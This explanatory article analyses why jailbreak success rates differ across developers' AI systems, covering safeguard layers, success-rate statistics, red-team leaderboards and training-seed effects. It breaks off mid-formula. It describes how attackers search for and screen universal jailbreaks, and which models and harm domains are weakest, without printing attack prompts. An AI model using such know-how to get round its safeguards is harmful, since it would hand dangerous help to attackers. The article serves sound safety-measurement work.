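# Why the same jailbreak works on one developer's AI model and fails on another's

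## Jailbreaks, success rates and the parts of a target system

A jailbreak is a way of wording or presenting a request so that an AI model gives help it would otherwise refuse. The models concerned are large language models, which produce text in reply to a text prompt. Developers, the companies that train and serve these models, teach them to refuse requests for things like malware or nerve agents. Many jailbreaks work only on a particular request, but a universal jailbreak works on most of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemistry or cybersecurity.

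Developers' models differ a great deal in how well they resist jailbreaks. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran the same attacks against four leading models from four developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest models and none against the two strongest. FAR.AI tested the models as online services, each with its own components around the model, and used an automated scoring procedure to decide which attacks had worked. A difference between two developers' results could therefore come from the model's training, the components around the model or the scoring.

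A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a checkpoint is a saved set of weights from one training run. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Safety training comes later and teaches the model what to refuse and how. A classifier layer is a set of separate detectors that check prompts, replies or the model's internal activity and can block an exchange. A developer can change this layer without changing the model's weights.

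The product a developer sells under a model's name includes more than the model's weights. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two products with the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public, while Mythos 5, which lacks some of the safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. A jailbreak test on cybersecurity requests would very likely find different success rates for the two, and none of the difference would come from the weights. The system being tested is therefore best called the target system, meaning everything between the prompt and the reply, including the weights, the filters, the interface and any standing instructions.

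### One request through a hosted system

Suppose an evaluator (the organization running the test) wraps a request for help with malware in a jailbreak and sends it to a hosted model through the developer's API, the interface that programs use instead of a chat window. The request then passes through roughly the following stages, though developers arrange them differently.

The system checks the input first. The interface can reject a malformed request with an error code before any model processes it. An input filter may then check the content. On Fable 5, if a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

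If the request gets through, the system assembles the full input to the model. FAR.AI's technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of this input as the system prompt, earlier turns of the conversation, descriptions of any tools, and the user's own prompt. The system prompt holds standing instructions, which the model treats as more trustworthy than anything the user writes.

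The weights then turn this input into text, piece by piece. Settings such as temperature control how random each word choice is, so a model can refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next. Many current models also write a long hidden chain of thought before they reply. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this reasoning helps its models follow the company's policies and resist attempts to get round them. It also gives the developer something extra to monitor.

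More detectors can act while the reply is being sent. On GPT-6 Astra, activation classifiers check the model's internal activity for patterns that suggest harmful content is coming. When they find one, the system pauses delivery while a separate check determines whether to block the reply or let it continue. In conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, a model called a "safety reasoner" also sorts replies by type of threat and blocks the high-risk ones.

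What the evaluator finally receives depends on where the request stopped. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page of documentation for programmers, describes three outcomes:

- an error code, if the input failed a validation check;
- an apparently successful response with a field that reads "refusal", if a classifier cut the reply off partway;
- ordinary text in which the model itself declines.

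If a classifier cuts off a reply, an evaluator who saved only the text has a partial reply and no record of why it ended. If the system falls back to another model, the evaluator may not know which model replied. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever the system switched to Opus 4.8, but *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that even professional testers could not easily tell which model they were getting. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed much like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests.

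Finally, a judge, which can be a person, a rule or a model, decides whether the reply counts as a success for the attacker. The judge belongs to the evaluator, not to the target system. Timm and colleagues used a language model to score each reply on how far it complied, how relevant it was to the request and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. They counted a reply as a success only if all three scores passed a threshold. Other evaluators use other rules, and *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that a reply can pass one judge and fail another.

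Evaluators do not all test the same parts of a system. FAR.AI sent its attacks through the developers' public APIs, so it also tested whatever defences were running there. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in its system card on the main model without the safeguards it uses in production, and says that the section therefore "only measures one layer of robustness". Two very different percentages for "GPT-6 Astra" could therefore both be correct, because they may come from tests of different parts of the system.

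### What an attack success rate estimates

The usual summary of a test is the attack success rate, or ASR. Write $P_i$ for the $i$-th harmful request, $R_i$ for the target system's reply to the attack built on it, and $J$ for the judge's verdict, which is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. With $n$ requests,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i).$$

If the judge finds 20 successes in 50 requests, the attack success rate (ASR) is 40%. The name is slightly misleading because the rate is a share of requests, not attacks. An evaluator who tries each request many times and counts it as a success if any attempt works will report a higher ASR for the same system than one who tries each request once.

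The formula describes what happened in one test, but people who compare developers want to know something more general. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) explain the difference with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those numbers describe the patients in the trial, while the claim that the new treatment is better concerns patients in general. The exact quantity behind such a claim is the estimand, and the number from the trial is an estimate of it. If the researchers had compared two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under the other, the comparison would have been invalid however many patients they enrolled, because the two estimands would have differed. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that jailbreak studies often make this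 kind of mistake.

Their remedy is to write down a threat model before testing. It has three parts:

- **Success criteria**, $s$: the verdict an ideal judge would give on any reply.
- **A distribution of requests**, $\mathcal{D}$: the population of harmful requests that the claim covers.
- **Conditions of attack**, $\mathcal{C}$: what the attacker knows, what resources and constraints apply, and how the attacker builds the jailbreak.

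For a target system $L$ and a single try per request, the estimand is then the probability

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\, s(L(P); P) = 1 \,\right],$$

with the conditions held fixed. In words, it is the chance that a request drawn from the population gets a reply that really is a violation. The evaluator never observes $\alpha$. The judge $J$ stands in for $s$, and a finite list of requests stands in for $\mathcal{D}$.

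All three parts matter when comparing models from different companies. The success criteria, for example, need to be the same for both models. Developers publish different usage policies, so an evaluator who scored each model against its own developer's policy would be estimating two different quantities.

A test list can also include requests that don't clearly violate the developer's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten "political activities" requests from an earlier study, which had reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models in that category. They found that only one of the ten would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied. Seven were borderline and two were not violations. A high success rate on such a list is weak evidence about any model's safety.

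The source of the attacks can bias the result. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of prompts from attacker models that had been instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI's older models did worse on this set, which the company says is to be expected. Similarly, attacks tuned against developer A's model should tend to make it look worse than developer B's.

Two success rates can estimate the same quantity and still measure it badly. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore say a comparison is meaningful only if the quantities behind the two rates are comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. Testing every system with the same procedure guarantees only part of this.

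### A measured gap as a sum

When two developers' systems get different success rates, the difference can be written as a piece of bookkeeping:

> measured gap = differences in weights + differences in safeguards + differences in test conditions + judging error + sampling noise

The weights term covers the effects of pretraining, safety training and chance on the checkpoint. It can be large even between two models from the same company. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques for the increase.

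The clearest sign of how large the safeguards term can be comes from ordinary requests rather than jailbreaks. OpenAI runs an access programme called Daybreak Blue for organisations that do authorised security work. OpenAI found that with this access, Astra's completion rate for writing demonstration exploits for software flaws rose from 2.4% to 92%, though the model's name stayed the same.

FAR.AI describes its test conditions as identical, and it did use the same procedure for every model, but Timm and colleagues list some settings that varied. They first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning and the other two models at high, and the cap on reply length ranged from 8,192 to 128,000 tokens (word fragments). They argue that neither difference affects the ranking, and their argument looks sound. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the lower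 setting worked against the two top-ranked models, and the shortest cap may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of replies.

Errors in judging whether an attack succeeded can affect the measured success rate more than everything else combined. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 96.0% for one family of attacks when the judge only checked for the absence of stock refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model scored the substance of the reply. At most one of those figures can be close to correct under any single definition of success.

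Sampling noise is the most familiar term and the easiest to calculate. If a system's true success rate is 50% and the test uses 50 independent requests, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such systems is about 10 points.

The terms of the sum are not independent. In an invented example, developer A's model alone complies with 40% of requests, and a filter catches nine in ten of those replies, so the service as a whole fails on 4%. Developer B's model complies with 10% and has no filter, so the measured gap is 6 points in A's favour. The effect attributed to each part depends on the order in which A's service is changed to match B's. Replacing A's weights with B's first lowers the rate from 4% to 1%, and removing the filter then raises it to 10%, so B's better weights account for 3 points and A's filter for 9. Removing the filter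 first raises the rate from 4% to 40%, and switching to B's weights then lowers it to 10%, so the weights account for 30 points and the filter for 36. Both calculations are correct. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one source depends on the state of another. To measure it, an evaluator has to test each model both with and without its filter, which for a hosted model usually requires the developer's cooperation.

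The parts of real systems are harder to separate than those in the example. OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each model because internal activity patterns differ between models, so it may be impossible to run A's filter on B's weights. On Fable 5, the classifiers determine which weights produce the reply. The evaluator's conduct may also change the target, since OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it considers higher risk. An evaluator who has spent a week sending jailbreaks from one account could be testing a more cautious system than the one a new customer uses.

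A judge's errors can also depend on the target system. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true success rate of 50% and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. With one system the judge more often misses real successes, and with the other it more often counts harmless replies as harmful, so the expected measured success rates are 46% and 60%. They also cite a real case, in which the developers of one attack found that their judges often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful reply, but rarely made that mistake on other models. Testing more requests would narrow the margin of error around the measured gap between systems, but would not correct this kind of error.

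## How far apart the developers are

Several evaluators have each run a single test on models from many developers and found large differences, but they measured them in different ways. FAR.AI's leaderboard is a good starting point because Timm and colleagues published enough detail for readers to redo much of the arithmetic.

### FAR.AI's test of four models

FAR.AI began with 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. These combine into more than 100 million possible attacks, so the team tested two samples. A program drew 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer (a person who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) wrote another 500 using combinations that tend to work. The team left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the target's replies. These can work better against well-defended models but cost much more to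 run.

The 360 harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for technical details with little or no legitimate use, and the other half stated a harmful purpose openly. Testing every attack on every request against four models would have required more than two million replies. The team therefore used a three-stage funnel, which it applied separately to each combination of attack, model and domain:

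1. The attack had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests.
2. It then had to succeed on at least 12 of 24 new requests.
3. The team ran the survivors on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of them, or 54 requests, counted as a universal jailbreak.

An attack with a true success rate of 75% across requests has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage, so the funnel should screen out few universal jailbreaks. The table counts each attack once if it was universal in at least one domain.

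| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 |

Without a jailbreak, the four models were much more alike. The team sent each request ten times with no attack and counted the model as complying if any of the ten replies passed the judge. Fable 5 complied with none of the 360 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini with one each, and Grok with 15. When the team asked the models to label the requests as harmful or safe, all four either labelled practically every request harmful or blocked it. The weaker models therefore identified the requests as harmful and usually refused them until someone added an attack.

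The team also tested three older models and found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Grok 4.3 had many, and random search found even more on its successor, Grok 4.5. These results make it less likely that the July ranking was an accident of one release, although two models per developer is a small sample.

### The "over a hundredfold" claim

According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the cost of breaking a model varied by more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI's results give very different ratios depending on which figures one compares:

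| Basis of comparison | Grok 4.5 | Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol | Implied minimum ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's headline costs | $58 | over $14,200 | about 245 |
| Share of random attacks that were universal | 6.3% | at most about 0.4% | about 16 |
| Share of expert attacks that were universal | 77% | at most about 0.8% | about 100 |
| Modelled cost without a cheap first screen, by domain | $719 to $954 | over $14,200 | 15 to 20 |

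The percentages for the two stronger models are upper limits because finding nothing in 1,000 tries does not prove that there is nothing to find. If a share $r$ of all possible random attacks were universal jailbreaks, the chance of missing them in 1,000 independent draws would be

$$(1-r)^{1000}.$$

If $r = 0.3\%$, the chance of seeing no successes in 1,000 attempts is still 5%. The team reported 95% Wilson intervals, a standard margin of error for proportions, and for zero in 1,000 the interval reaches almost 0.4%. Grok's 6.3% is about 16 times that upper limit, and Gemini's 1.8% is about 5 times. The true ratios could be far higher, but we can't tell from the random attacks.

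The 500 failed expert attacks are weaker evidence for a ratio of 100 than they seem, because the calculation wrongly treats them as independent. One person wrote them all and deliberately used the same trusted techniques many times, so a model that resists one of those techniques will probably resist many of the attacks containing it.

The headline costs of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini are averages of what FAR.AI spent testing each model per universal jailbreak found. They imply that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. Gemini's average is 4.8 times Grok's because FAR.AI found 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks for Grok and spent 1.4 times as much on Gemini.

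For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the same calculation would mean dividing by zero. Timm and colleagues instead modelled an attacker who takes attacks one at a time, screens each on 8 requests, confirms the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first universal jailbreak. Roughly,

> expected cost = price per test × tests per attack × attacks tried before a success

with a correction for attacks that are near-copies of each other. If the search had found nothing, the team assumed about three successes in place of zero. Three is the largest expected number that would still leave a 5% chance of finding none. This assumption produces the $14,200.

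The $14,200 figure calls for caution because it is identical for every model and domain in which random search found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini. That would be a surprising coincidence if it reflected each model's own price per test. It also stays the same with or without the cheap first screen. For Grok, the screen lowers the modelled cost from between $719 and $954 to between $102 and $206, depending on the domain. Screening should save even more on a well-defended model, because nearly every attack would fail after 8 tests and never reach the longer stage. The $14,200 therefore looks like a limit for an attacker who does not screen, and the fair comparison is with Grok's unscreened costs, which gives a ratio of 15 to 20, close to the one from the random counts. For Gemini, the same comparison gives roughly 2 to 8.

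The formula also depends on API prices, so if a developer doubled its prices, the estimated cost of breaking its model would double even if its safeguards stayed the same. FAR.AI warns that its dollar figures assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, and that they measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for one.

The two ways of calculating costs give different answers for Grok's weakest domain. By average spending, it is cyber, at $24 per universal jailbreak. In the cost model, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where random search succeeded, at $206, and chemistry is the cheapest, at $102. One likely reason is that the average counts near-copies as separate jailbreaks, while the cost model discounts them. The order of the four AI models is more consistent. When the team changed the cost model's assumptions one at a time, Grok was always the cheapest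 to break, followed by Gemini.

### How a 75% cut-off magnifies a gap

Counting universal jailbreaks can make a moderate difference between models look very large, because each attack either meets a cut-off or doesn't. In an invented example, each of 1,000 attacks has an 80% chance of working on any given request against developer A's model and a 60% chance against developer B's. Each attack is tried on 72 requests and counts as universal if it works on at least 54, so chance determines which attacks qualify. About 880 would count as universal on A's model and about 6 on B's. The counts differ by a factor of almost 150, although the success rates differ by a factor of only 1.3.

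Real attacks vary in strength, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. The cut-off can also hide a gap between models. If the best attack worked on 70% of requests against one model and 5% against another, both would score zero, even though an attacker would much prefer the first. FAR.AI's zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore do not mean that every harmful request failed.

The judge's mistakes also matter more near a cut-off. FAR.AI's judge missed about 24% of the successes that human labellers identified. If it missed them evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal.

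A high cut-off still makes sense because planning a chemical attack takes many answers, so a method that works nearly every time is more useful to an attacker than one that works occasionally. The team tried cut-offs from 60% to 90% in its cost model, and the models' ranking did not change. The count of universal jailbreaks is best read as a measure of how many reliable attacks exist, not of how often attacks on a model succeed.

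The size of the gap also depends on the mix of attacks. Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini on random attacks but only 1.7 times as many on expert attacks, because the expert's choices helped more against Gemini.

### How long experts need to break a model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, instead measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that extracts harmful information about as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would provide. Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks there, reported in his December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks* that some developers' latest models took about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

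That is a tenfold difference, measured without any cut-off on the number of attacks. It also reflects what a determined person can do, since the experts adapt their attacks as they go. But time is, as Davies called it, "a pretty rough metric", since the result depends on who is attacking and what they already know. The team broke one model in about 10 minutes using an attack that was already public. AISI does not name the models, and each time comes from one effort against one system, so there is no way to tell how much the times would vary if a second team repeated the work.

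Differences over time can be larger than differences between developers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the model that took 10 minutes to jailbreak with another leading system released six months later, which required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. A comparison between one developer's new model and another's old one could therefore mostly reflect the models' difference in age.

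By the time of that report, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, which is a reason to read the zeros on FAR.AI's leaderboard cautiously. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are newer than the systems in AISI's report, but FAR.AI deliberately left out the adaptive attacks that human experts rely on.

### The gap depends on the type of harm

AISI's largest contrast at a single point in time was within one model. Davies said his team needed about five hours to break it on a narrow category of biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. That is a 30-fold difference between types of request, compared with a tenfold difference between developers. AISI probably picked these examples to illustrate the range, so they are not averages, but they show that a developer can be among the hardest to attack on some requests and among the easiest on others.

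FAR.AI's data show the same pattern. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models, so an evaluator who ran only that test would have reported no gap between the developers. In the other four domains, the same 1,000 attacks clearly separated Grok and Gemini from the other two models. Even the expert's attacks produced no universal jailbreak in biology on Grok 4.5, although they had produced 10 on Grok 4.3.

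Biology was also the one domain in which all four services blocked most of the harmful requests before the model replied. With no jailbreak applied, every service stopped at least 80% of the biological requests at this point. Cyber requests looked very different:

| Share of plain requests blocked before the model replied | Biological | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% to 100% | 81% to 94% |
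| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% to 100% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 81% to 83% | 0% |

The ranges cover the two halves of the request list. The difference between developers depends on the domain. But the blocking rates do not explain the whole pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked fewer than 3% of the chemical requests at this stage and still had no universal jailbreak in chemistry, so later defences or the model itself must have stopped the attacks.

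AISI offers two reasons for the uneven protection. Developers may design some monitoring for only one category of misuse. They can also block requests aggressively in categories with few legitimate uses without turning away many honest customers. The second reason fits cybersecurity well, because defenders and attackers often ask the same questions, so aggressive blocking would turn away honest customers too.

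### Newer models and Chinese developers

Later in 2026, other evaluators ran common tests on many more models. One of them, the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. On its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 1.4% of attempts on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological weapons succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The rates for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released in the same week of November, were 5.7% and 6.2%, about four times and twice as high. In July, FAR.AI had counted universal jailbreaks for the same two developers and found 18 for one and none for the other. The two tests used different models, attacks and judges, so the narrower gap is weak evidence of progress at either company. Part of the change probably comes from reporting a rate instead of a count above a cut-off.

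Gray Swan also ran a public contest in November 2026 in which people attacked 24 models without knowing which was which. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, failing on 0.3% of attempts, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, failing on 11.4%, a 38-fold difference. However, this compares only the two extremes, and the gap between extremes tends to grow as more models are tested, even if typical developers are no further apart.

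A second ranking agreed with FAR.AI's on first and last place. In August 2026, the security vendor F5 (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last. The later version of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks the newer Grok 4.7 High third, behind two Claude models. If the scores are comparable across editions, SpaceXAI moved from last to near the top within a few releases, and a developer's rank in July 2026 is a poor predictor of its next model's rank.

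Some common tests are less useful for comparing companies. MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, tested 39 systems with one jailbreak protocol and found that none scored better under attack than on plain harmful requests, but it did not name the systems. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of 56 models, including some with open weights, which anyone can download and run. The company tested the closed models through their developers' own services and ran the open ones itself without safety classifiers. A motivated attacker would probably encounter each kind of model this way, but a gap between open and closed models on the index includes the effect of the missing classifiers.

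This matters for Chinese developers, many of whom release their weights. FAR.AI's four-company leaderboard includes none of them, but its researchers tested two Chinese models separately. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that Moonshot's model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and up to 99.4% with one fixed attack. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports attack success rates of 98% to 100% in every domain tested. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged.

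These results show that both models have very weak protection against at least one known attack. They do not show how far the two models are behind Grok or Gemini, because FAR.AI did not report results for the same attack on all of them. The best single attack will also always make a model look worse than the average of 1,000 random ones. Government testing of the Kimi models has not filled this gap. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers how well the model can carry out cyber tasks, such as turning a known software flaw into a working exploit. A model's score on such a test does not show how often it refuses malicious requests.

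In November 2025 researchers who sent one fixed set of attack prompts to models from many providers also found wide differences between them.

### Whether more capable models resist better

Differences in capability appear to explain little of the gap between developers. More capable models might resist attacks better because they understand what an attacker is trying to do. To check this, AISI used data from a public attack competition it ran with Gray Swan, and compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. A straight line through the points accounts for about 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$, a correlation of about 0.3). Davies noted that the more capable models did tend to be slightly more resistant.

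The strongest models were not clearly ahead in the competition, which is good evidence against the simple version of the explanation, that capability alone makes models hard to jailbreak.

Capability could still affect how well a model resists jailbreaks despite the low $R^2$, because it could both help and hurt. A more capable model may see through a disguised request, but AISI points out that it may also understand a language or code that a weaker monitoring model cannot read, which gives the attacker a way past the monitor. These effects could roughly cancel out across a group of models. Noise in either measurement would also lower the $R^2$, and GPQA covers only one kind of ability. The data also do not show what would happen if one developer made its model more capable and left every safeguard unchanged.

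AISI attributes most of the variation to how much effort and money companies put into building and testing their defences. The weak correlation leaves 90% of the variation unexplained, but it doesn't show that effort and money account for it. Better evidence comes from the model that took five hours to break on biology and 10 minutes on other topics. Its general capability was the same throughout, so the difference must come from something specific to the domain. Davies attributes it to the company's targeted work on a small set of requests.

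## Pretraining data and chance differences between training runs

Chance may explain part of the difference in which jailbreaks work on two developers' models. Pretraining starts from random weights and takes documents in a random order, so a developer who trained the same model twice on the same data would get two different sets of weights. Evaluators normally see only the run that the developer released. If a second run would have resisted different jailbreaks, or more of them, then some of the difference that seems to reflect the developer's skill is due to chance.

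*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) found that, in small models, chance largely determines which jailbreaks work on a model, while the pretraining data has more influence on how often jailbreaks work overall.

### 150 models from 25 collections of text

Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of small language models, and mainly used those with 1 billion parameters (weights). These models were pretrained on 25 data recipes, which are different ways of choosing, filtering and mixing text. Each recipe had three pretraining runs that differed only in the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. The seed sets both the initial weights and the order of the documents. This produced 75 base models, which are models that have only been pretrained.

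The team then post-trained all 75 base models with the same published procedure, which teaches a model to follow instructions. About 111,000 of the 866,000 examples in its first stage are for safety training. The team post-trained each base model twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which made 150 models.

Every model received the same 3,212 jailbreak prompts and produced 20 replies to each, almost 10 million in all. An automated judge called WildGuard labelled each reply as a refusal or a non-refusal. A prompt that got past a model on 15 of 20 tries has a non-refusal rate of 75% for that model, and each model has 3,212 such rates.

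Two models could have the same average jailbreak success rate and fail on quite different prompts, so the results for each prompt are needed to see which jailbreaks work on which model.

### Correcting a correlation for noise

The team compared the patterns of two models by calculating the correlation $r$ between their lists of rates. $r$ is 1 if the rates rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship. But 20 replies give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even two identical models would score below 1.

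The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this problem in 1904:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

Here $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the reliabilities of the two lists. A list's reliability is its expected correlation with a second list from the same model, based on 20 fresh replies per prompt. The team estimated it by splitting each model's 20 replies to each prompt into two sets of ten, making a list from each set, and correlating the two lists. Lists based on ten replies per prompt are noisier than lists based on 20, so a standard formula adjusts the correlation upward. If the two half-lists correlate at 0.90, for example, the reliability of the full list is $2 \times 0.90 / (1 + 0.90)$, or about 0.95.

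If two models' lists correlate at 0.90 and have reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.96, the corrected correlation is $0.90 / \sqrt{0.95 \times 0.96}$, or 0.94. The study's corrections were similar in size. On the team's main data recipe, the correction raised the average correlation between models from different pretraining runs from 0.767 to 0.811.

The correction removes only the noise from sampling replies. If the judge makes the same mistake on both models, the correlation can still be too high.

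### Which jailbreaks break a model

The table compares pairs of models by what they have in common. All of them had the same post-training procedure.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Correlation after removing general attack and request effects | Reliable jailbreaks that are also reliable on the other model | Leads of 10 to 20 points between attacks that reverse on the other model |
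|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.946 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Data only | 0.811 | 0.421 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.365 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Changing the order of the post-training examples made almost no difference to the pattern. A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The pairs' correlations ranked in this order in all 25 recipes. Chang and colleagues had predicted that the data would matter at least as much as the run, so they were not looking for this result.

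Even models trained on different data in different runs correlate at 0.779, because some attacks work on nearly every model and some requests are ones nearly every model refuses. The second column removes this shared part. It uses 1,212 prompts that combine 91 attack templates (reusable wordings) with 300 harmful requests. For each model, the team estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both. The remainder shows whether a template works unusually well with a particular request. On that measure, two runs on the same data were much less similar.

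The ranking of attacks also changed between runs. The same template was the most successful on both models in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs, compared with 67% of pairs that differed only in post-training seed. The team tested each template on only 5 to 24 prompts, so the top template would sometimes change even without a new pretraining run, and the 67% figure gives a rough idea of how often. A new pretraining run was less likely to reverse one template's lead over another when the lead was large, but it still reversed 8.9% of leads above 20 points.

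However, a new training run mostly changes how well each attack works and seldom makes a strong attack useless. The tenth of prompts that worked best against one model succeeded only about 7% less often against a model from another run on the same data. Only about 0.2% of prompts worked at least nine times in ten on one run and at most one time in ten on another.

The pattern is distinctive enough to identify a run. The team took one model from each of the 75 runs and looked for its closest match among the models with the other post-training seed. The closest match came from the same run every time when they used all the prompts, and 98% of the time when they used 50 random ones.

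### Repeating a run with the same seed

Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more with the same seed, keeping the initial weights and document order the same. Models from these reruns correlated with the original run's models, and with each other, at 0.844 on average. On the same data recipe, the figure was 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models from a single run, so keeping the seed preserved only a little of the pattern.

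Training runs with the same seed probably differ because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, which slightly changes the rounding. In a test of three such runs, the weights already differed after one training step. By the end of training, the first rerun's weights were 94% as far from the original run's as the weights of a run with a different seed were.

The team also traced part of the difference to the models' internal activity. Earlier research had found that a model's tendency to refuse follows a particular direction in this activity. For each prompt, the team replaced one model's value along this direction with the value from a model from another run. The correlation between the two models then moved about halfway to the level seen between two models from the same run. This suggests that runs differ partly in how strongly each prompt triggers refusal, although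 the team tested only one data recipe.

### Checking the judge against people

WildGuard was not very accurate on these prompts. In one audit, it labelled 55% of replies as non-refusals, while human labellers labelled only 30% that way. Two models from the same run often write nearly identical replies, so WildGuard could have made the same mistake on both, which would make the models look more alike than they were.

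To test this, two authors labelled 1,200 replies from four models without seeing which model wrote each reply or how the judge had labelled it. By their labels, the correlation was 0.156 higher for models from the same run than for models from different runs (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). By the judge's labels on the same replies, the difference was 0.203. These differences are not corrected for noise, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.173 above.

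The human labels are good evidence that the judge did not create the effect, but four models are too few to estimate its size precisely. One of the two labellers had also registered the prediction the team was testing. The other labeller's labels gave a smaller difference, 0.124, with an interval that barely excluded zero.

### How often a model breaks

The data recipe seems to matter more for a model's overall non-refusal rate. Statisticians call the part of a total spread that comes from one source a variance component. Chang and colleagues split the variance in the 150 models' average rates into three components:

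| Source | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The intervals are too wide to rank the shares reliably, and the ranking also depends on the judge. With a second judge, Qwen3Guard, the shares became 23%, 49% and 28%, making the pretraining run's share the largest. The safest conclusion is that both data and chance matter.

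The effects are easier to judge in percentage points. The standard deviation was 3.5 points between data recipes, 2.7 between pretraining runs on the same data and 2.1 between post-training seeds. The two chance components together give

$$\sqrt{2.7^2 + 2.1^2} \approx 3.4,$$

so a single model's rate is typically about 3.4 points from the average for its data recipe. When two models come from different recipes, the chance part of the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 4.9 points.

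This is enough to reverse the order of recipes with similar scores. When the team compared recipes using one model from each, 23% of comparisons gave the opposite order from the averages of all six models per recipe. The figure was 45%, close to chance, for recipes less than one point apart, and under 1% for recipes at least eight points apart.

Repeating the pretraining reduces the standard error more than repeating the post-training. Three pretraining runs with one post-training seed each reduce it from 3.4 to 2.0 points, while four post-training seeds on a single pretraining run reduce it only to 2.9. By the team's formula, reaching 1 point would take 12 pretraining runs.

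### What one flagship model per developer can show

With one model from each developer, an evaluator cannot separate the developer's methods from the luck of the run. Write $Y_{dr}$ for the true success rate of attacks on run $r$ from developer $d$. Then

$$Y_{dr} = \mu + D_d + R_{dr},$$

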